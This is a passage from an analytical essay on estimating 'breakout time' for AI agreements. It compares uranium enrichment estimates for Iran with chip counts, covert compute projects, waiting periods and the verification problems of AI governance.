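Under the proposal, the limits would also change as AI research progressed. If someone published a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the destruction of the best permitted models and a return to the previous generation. If someone released a powerful model openly, the authority would lower the cap on chips. These adjustments follow from the logic of breakout time, but they would be very hard to negotiate, since a leak in one country could force companies in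 every other country to give up their best product.

### Plan A and the secret project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much a chip shortage slows research. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group would like governments to do. In the main version, called Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and put off superintelligence until 2040. The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan works only if neither could build superintelligence first with chips the other had missed. A supplement on covert projects estimates how long it would take to do so.

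The supplement considers a Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal, and assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. A reader quoted its main result in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research. Such an effort could end up with 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. In the branch of the scenario that follows a secret project, the project has fewer, about 500,000. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 in the scenario, roughly half of them used for AI research.

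The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold makes the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If the ratio held for every further factor of ten, a project with 500,000 chips would progress about 60 times more slowly than a world using 100 million chips for research. It would be 18 times slower at the low end of the interval and 120 times slower at the high end.

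The scenario's secret project is faster than the simple ratio implies. One reader worked out from the scenario's charts that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the pause takes full effect, while an unrestrained race would get there in 2031. That is a slowdown of 10- to 15-fold. Two advantages that the ratio leaves out presumably explain the difference. No single company has all the world's research chips, so the gap to the leader is smaller than 200-fold, and the secret project can read everyone else's published research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, puts the time at "somewhere north of a decade".

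The reader who did this calculation was baffled that a year's work could take a secret project more than ten years, especially when nearly all algorithmic research would be public. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and a secret project would have very little of it. Plan A is also designed to get most of its improvement from larger training runs and to limit algorithmic advances, because a secret project can copy published algorithms but not the data centers needed for large runs.

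Another reader pointed out that, by one common estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform at least 1.5 million times as many operations per second as a human brain. A project with that much hardware might need only the right algorithm. The reply repeated that Plan A holds algorithms back, but the reader asked what would stop the project from inventing the forbidden ones itself. That seems to be a real gap. The comparison with brains suggests that a shortage of chips is a weaker barrier than the 2044 date implies if a much more efficient algorithm exists, though it doesn't show how to find one.

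Tom Davidson, another critic, objected that under Plan A the world keeps building data centers with declared chips while the rules keep much of their capacity away from the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, governments could redirect all of that capacity at once. The AI Futures Project accepts the concern and suggests working out a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce. The objection matters for any breakout estimate because a state that openly quits the deal could need far less time than one that cheats in secret.

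The estimate of more than a decade also depends on when the deal starts. A member of the project wrote that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, and that in the scenario it begins about a year before that. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo and Dean co-wrote both the forecast and the scenario. If the forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late for the estimate to apply.

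### A country that loses most of its chips

A secret project under Plan A has few chips and little prospect of getting more. Another 2026 model covers a country that loses most of its chips but can replace them. The model's author concludes that military strikes on computing infrastructure would delay superintelligence in the United States or China by roughly one to five years.

The model has four inputs:

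- a target in effective compute for each milestone, such as the full automation of AI research
- a forecast of the world's chip stock by Romeo Dean, probably the one in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which has the stock growing 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027
- each country's share, which for China is 14% (from the two ChinaTalk estimates), falling to 9% as export controls tighten
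- the AI Futures Project's model of how compute drives software progress

The author then removes some of the compute and compares the new timeline with the old one. Even a loss of 90% has little effect if it happens once and chip production continues, because each year's new chips outnumber all the existing ones. The table shows what happens if the country loses 90% of a stock that was growing 2.25-fold a year, but later deliveries arrive as planned.

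| Time since the loss | Stock as a share of what was planned | Months behind plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 34 |
| 1 year | 60% | 8 |
| 2 years | 82% | 3 |
| 3 years | 92% | 1 |

In the model, losing the ability to make chips delays progress far more than losing chips does, with a peak delay almost ten times as long. But this is true only early on, because future production hardly matters once a country has installed most of the chips it needs. Losing both chips and production doesn't raise the peak much, though the delay stays large for longer. The longest delays come when the country also keeps losing 90% of its new chips every month.

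Gains in software efficiency limit even those delays. If a country were held to a tenth of its planned compute, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make up the shortfall in 2.1 years. But having fewer chips would also slow the research that produces these gains, and with the AI Futures Project's sixfold slowdown, recovery would take more than 12 years. The model gives much shorter delays because it assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research as superintelligence approaches. When the compute was lost in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less in every scenario in the model.

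A government could also hand the surviving chips to its leading developer. In the model, that company gets 90% of what is left and uses all of it for research, whereas before it spent 37% of its best computing power on serving customers. If the company had owned a quarter of the national stock, its research would have used about 16% of the total. After a 90% loss and a government takeover, it would have 9% of the original total, so its research compute would fall by only about 43%. In the model, the takeover nearly cancels the combined loss of chips and production. With smaller losses, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

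The results assume that a country keeps to its original building schedule whatever the cost. A country that couldn't afford this, or didn't want to, would face a longer delay than the model gives. The author accepts that private investors would probably cut funding after the first data centers were destroyed, but argues that a government might step in if it considered the technology important enough.

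### A six-week delay at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh reports. In the AI Futures Project's model, this postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

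A six-week wait therefore causes a delay of about two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep improving methods with existing models. Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. These waiting periods have a much larger effect in the model because they delay every round of AI-assisted research instead of one run.

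| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
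| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. This is because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

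The two sets of results come from the same model, so they are not independent. Plan A and the estimate of one to five years also rely on the AI Futures Project's work on software progress, and forecasts from that work were recently far off. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that, in forecasts less than three months old, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up implied by METR's November figures. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

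They fixed this by keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The median date for full automation of AI research was then February 2027. It moved later when they also required a slower pace in May 2026, because the acceleration since then looked less steep than in the typical run. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest and latest of these dates are more than a year apart, several times longer than any delay in the table.

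## What carries over from centrifuges to AI chips, and what does not

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. In this comparison, uranium corresponds to the data the chips process, since the chips, like centrifuges, are not used up. The next table extends the comparison to the terms of a breakout estimate.

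| Uranium | AI | What they share | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWU | FLOP | Both measure work, which more machines finish sooner | The SWU needed for a given product never change, but the FLOP needed for a given ability fall every year |
| Output per centrifuge | Chip speed times utilization | Analysts infer both from production records | A chip has a published top speed, but no inspector records what it achieves |
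| Kilograms per weapon | FLOP target | Time is proportional to both | Published uranium targets differ by a factor of about 1.4, FLOP targets by 500 |
| Enriched stock | Existing model weights | Both contain work that someone has already done | A bomb uses up its uranium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Weaponization | Work after training | Both follow the step that the formula covers | A state may be able to use a model almost as soon as training ends |

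The difference in the first row affects how long an estimate stays valid. The 4,823 SWU in the first worked example would have been the same in 1941, when Dirac introduced the value function, because better centrifuges do the work faster without reducing the amount needed. Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed, so an AI estimate needs a date for its target as well as for its chip count.

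Chip speed is easier to bound than centrifuge output. Early published estimates for the IR-1 were often two to three times too high, and outsiders had no published maximum to check them against. A chip cannot exceed its peak speed, so an analyst who assumes 50% utilization can underestimate a violator's speed by at most a factor of two, provided the analyst also assumes the right number format. Finding the actual utilization is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best utilization a given cluster could reach on a given task as an open research problem.

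Existing weights are the hardest term to put into the formula. Separative work adds up exactly, so an analyst can calculate that a state with enough 5% uranium has done 71% of the enrichment work. No similar function gives the FLOP a state saves by starting from DeepSeek-R1, because the saving depends on what the state wants the new model to do. A developer without the weights can also save work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to *AI Breakout Time*, this is a quick and cheap way to get within one or two generations of the frontier.

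*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that knowledge about nuclear weapons has often not been enough to build one. But someone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that a nuclear weapon needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, while a released model can spread freely. Later training steps such as reinforcement learning still take time, but much of this work runs on the same chips, so an analyst could include it in the FLOP target.

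### How errors combine

Both formulas divide a target by the number of machines times the output of each. Doubling the target doubles the estimated time, and doubling either of the other inputs halves it, so errors in the inputs multiply.

Suppose that three inputs are independent and that each is uncertain by a factor of 2, so its true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. Some of the errors will usually cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a typical combined factor of

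$$2^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 3.3$$

If all three errors push the estimate in the same direction, it is off by a factor of $2^3 = 8$. The earlier example, in which 100,000 chips match Grok 4 in 145 days, would have a typical range of 44 to 481 days and extremes of 18 and 1,157 days.

The extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent. If each input has a 90% chance of lying within its range, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true time is more than eight times the estimate is about 0.2%. But analysts who want a worst case choose the pessimistic end of every range, so their result differs from the central estimate by the full factor of 8.

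The same method works for analysts' published ranges. In the next table, "spread" means the highest value divided by the lowest, so an input that is uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction has a spread of 4.

| Estimate | Spread of each input | Typical combined spread | Extreme spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in 2015, known feed | Uranium per weapon 1.4, output per IR-1 1.3, machines 2 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
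| China, agreed FLOP target | Chips 6, utilization 2.5, number format 2 | 8.4 | 30 |
| China, no agreed target | The same three, and the target 500 | About 700 | 15,000 |

The last row shows why better chip counts would do little to settle the dispute over 16 chips. The target alone has a spread of 500, and the other three inputs together raise the typical spread only to about 700. Negotiators could reduce the typical spread to 8.4 by writing a single target into an agreement, but they still wouldn't know whether that target was related to danger.

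### Lessons from the Iran estimates

The Iran estimates suggest that analysts should publish every input. Anyone can find the cause of the thousandfold gap between the two training times for 16 chips, because both calculations list their assumptions. Nobody outside the US government can check Kerry's estimate of "about two months" in the same way. Gan follows good practice with a table that marks which values are assumptions, which come from the AI Futures Project and which the model implies. Readers can see, for example, that the share of a trailing country's initial progress that comes from copying the leader, 81%, is a model result and not a measurement.

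But governments have reasons to withhold their inputs. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that data proving compliance could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are. For sensitive assessments, Daley suggests that a trusted panel protect the methods but release its conclusions and uncertainty ranges, which is more than the US government ever published about its twelve-month estimate.

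An estimate should also come with a range, but a single range for all AI targets, from two days to a thousand years, would only show that the targets differ. Fixing a target and then giving the range due to chips and utilization is more informative. Albright and Burkhard did something similar for Iran in 2020, when they gave a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months and traced it mostly to the enrichment of Iran's stock. The margin in *AI Breakout Time* is three years to be confident of one, which is close to the factor of 3.3 above.

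Differences in the assumed starting stock of uranium caused most of the spread in the Iran estimates, both before the deal and after the 2025 strikes, so an AI estimate should specify which model a violator would start from. Under the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues, a violator using the same chips would exceed the limit on improving an old model ten times sooner than the limit on training a new one. The lesson carries over only in part, because negotiators could lengthen Iran's breakout time by having it dilute or sell its uranium, but they can't do the same with a model that anyone can already download. They also need to know only which models a state has, since extra copies of a model don't shorten training.

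People have repeatedly confused breakout time with the time to a bomb, so analysts should keep the production step separate from the whole project. The AI formula leaves out power supply, networking, software and construction, which could take up most of the schedule, just as installing centrifuges accounted for 80% to 90% of CSIS's estimate for Iran after the strikes. The production step is harder to separate for AI, because the FLOP target may or may not include reinforcement learning.

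### When the stock is too large or too uncertain

Iran's breakout time stopped being informative once the country had plenty of uranium enriched to 60%, and it became almost impossible to estimate once inspectors lost track of that uranium. Both problems already exist for AI chips. For example, China has far more chips than it would need for a training run at the draft agreement's limit.

The world's chip count also has a large gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that analysts can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. It estimates that they could also trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Tracing a chip to its owner is also a much weaker check than inspecting it.

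How much this gap matters depends on the amount needed for a violation. In June 2025 inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's estimated stock of 60% enriched uranium, and 8 kg is about a quarter of what one weapon takes on Iran Watch's assumptions. Reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP in 8.6 months takes about 45 H100s, so a million untraced chips, if each is as fast as an H100, is more than 20,000 times the number needed. For a run the size of Grok 4's, which takes 22,000 H100s, it is 45 times the number needed.

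Ordinary companies probably own most of the untraced chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* describes even 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal in one place, so the untraced chips don't imply that anyone has a secret cluster of a million. But the comparison shows that a breakout estimate based on declared chips could be meaningful for a high limit long before it is for a low one.

### Nobody inspects AI chips

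The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. States declare their nuclear material and its locations, and inspectors then measure it. Outsiders learned the average output of an IR-1 this way. No organization does anything similar for chips, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose one. They expect hiring to be difficult, because senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million a year and international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. The organization would also have to revise its procedures constantly, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

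Nuclear inspection took decades to become reliable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure of the IAEA's strongest system, which also looks for undeclared sites. An earlier system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. An AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centers would have the same weakness.

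Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, while chips give off no such signal, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. But far fewer companies can make advanced chips than dual-use nuclear equipment. Each type of such equipment on one international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and *AI Breakout Time* puts its output at about 60 a year. This concentration would help inspectors count future chips, but not locate existing ones.

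Baker argues that, with preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing company secrets and starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that many of the necessary technologies still did not exist or had not been tested against determined cheating. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could finish in 12 days.

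### A target that moves

The physics of a nuclear explosion keeps the published uranium targets close together. Most analysts use between 20 and 27.8 kg of weapon-grade uranium, so the highest target is 1.4 times the lowest. Including Zarif's worst case of 15 kg raises that ratio to 1.9. The targets also stay valid from year to year.

A FLOP target has no comparable fixed basis. Scher and colleagues set their target at a third of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025, and would let a technical body adjust it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. If training efficiency triples annually, a threshold that was exactly right would be three times too high a year later, an error larger than the whole disagreement over uranium.

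Daley raises the related problem that a model can gain abilities without new training if it uses more computing power for each answer. A state could then reach a dangerous ability without a training run for inspectors to find. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, because using uranium for longer doesn't enrich it further.

AI can also speed up AI research, whereas enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges run faster. Enrichment does move faster through its later stages, but the value function gives the exact share of work in each stage. In Gan's example, a leading developer needs about 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to AI that outperforms all human scientists, and only three more to finish. That result depends partly on the assumption that research becomes ten times as fast between the two points with the same computing power.

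Gan's model also shows how a response time can become outdated during a pause. In the model, a country starts six months behind a leader that has stopped. If the country breaks the agreement on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. Computing power doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so the country catches up in 8.6 months if it breaks the agreement after one year, and in 5.7 months if it does so after two. An inspector who takes ten months to discover either of these later violations meets a one-year standard but is too late. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast for any country.

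The 2015 deal avoided this problem by limiting centrifuges and uranium, which kept breakout time near a year while those limits lasted. An AI agreement could do the same by limiting chip stocks. In Gan's equations, catch-up time falls during a pause only because computing power keeps growing, so capping computing power would hold catch-up time constant.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Supporters of the analogy mostly use it to argue for controlling chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", which includes knowing where they are. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its benchmark scores. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training to enrichment and argues that outsiders can detect and monitor large data centers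 as they do nuclear power plants.

The correlation between training compute and capability is a good reason to track chips, but it doesn't justify a particular FLOP target. Even when models follow the trend closely across many orders of magnitude of compute, the amount needed for one specific ability can remain uncertain by a factor of ten.

Klyman and Piliero accept that centrifuges and chips are both finite physical inputs, but consider the differences more important. A country can produce nuclear power without making weapon-grade uranium, so inspectors have a clear threshold to monitor. There is no similar threshold between harmless and harmful AI models, because a model that helps design medicines might also help someone make a poison. This is a serious problem for AI breakout estimates, which measure the time needed to reach a threshold. Klyman and Piliero also note that companies built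 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two. This difference matters less for a breakout estimate, since a government breaking an agreement could take over its companies' chips.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the strategic value of AI rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. If so, an AI breakout time has no natural end point and measures only the time until a state crosses a limit set by an agreement. The article acknowledges that superintelligence might create a sudden advantage but considers this unproven. It also argues that chips are too hard to control to be treated like enriched uranium, because smugglers move them and Chinese companies will eventually make their own. This is a better argument against permanent control than against breakout estimates, which can count smuggled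 and Chinese-made chips.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the harshest criticism, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this phrase.) In their view, nobody can inspect or limit chip-hours, model weights or engineering talent, and China would cheat on any agreement. They recommend much stricter export controls instead.

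But a government that tries to deny chips to a rival also needs to know how many the rival has and what it could train with them. It can estimate both without a treaty, as the United States did with its breakout estimates for Iran before the 2015 deal and after leaving it. Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger case about verification. The Iran estimates relied heavily on inspectors' data throughout, and after the inspectors left, published breakout times ranged from days to years.

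*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. It concludes that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology differ greatly, and that critics expect the wrong thing from it. The analogy can supply concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a fair defense of studying the Iran estimates, but it would justify almost any historical comparison, and it doesn't show that a one-year breakout time gives the same protection for AI as it did for uranium.

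Daley makes the narrower claim that the analogy is "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about detection and uncertainty, but rivals who accept a nuclear balance may not accept one in AI if they expect the winner to gain a lasting monopoly. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not on seismology. American negotiators later made the same kind of judgment when they chose a twelve-month breakout time for Iran.
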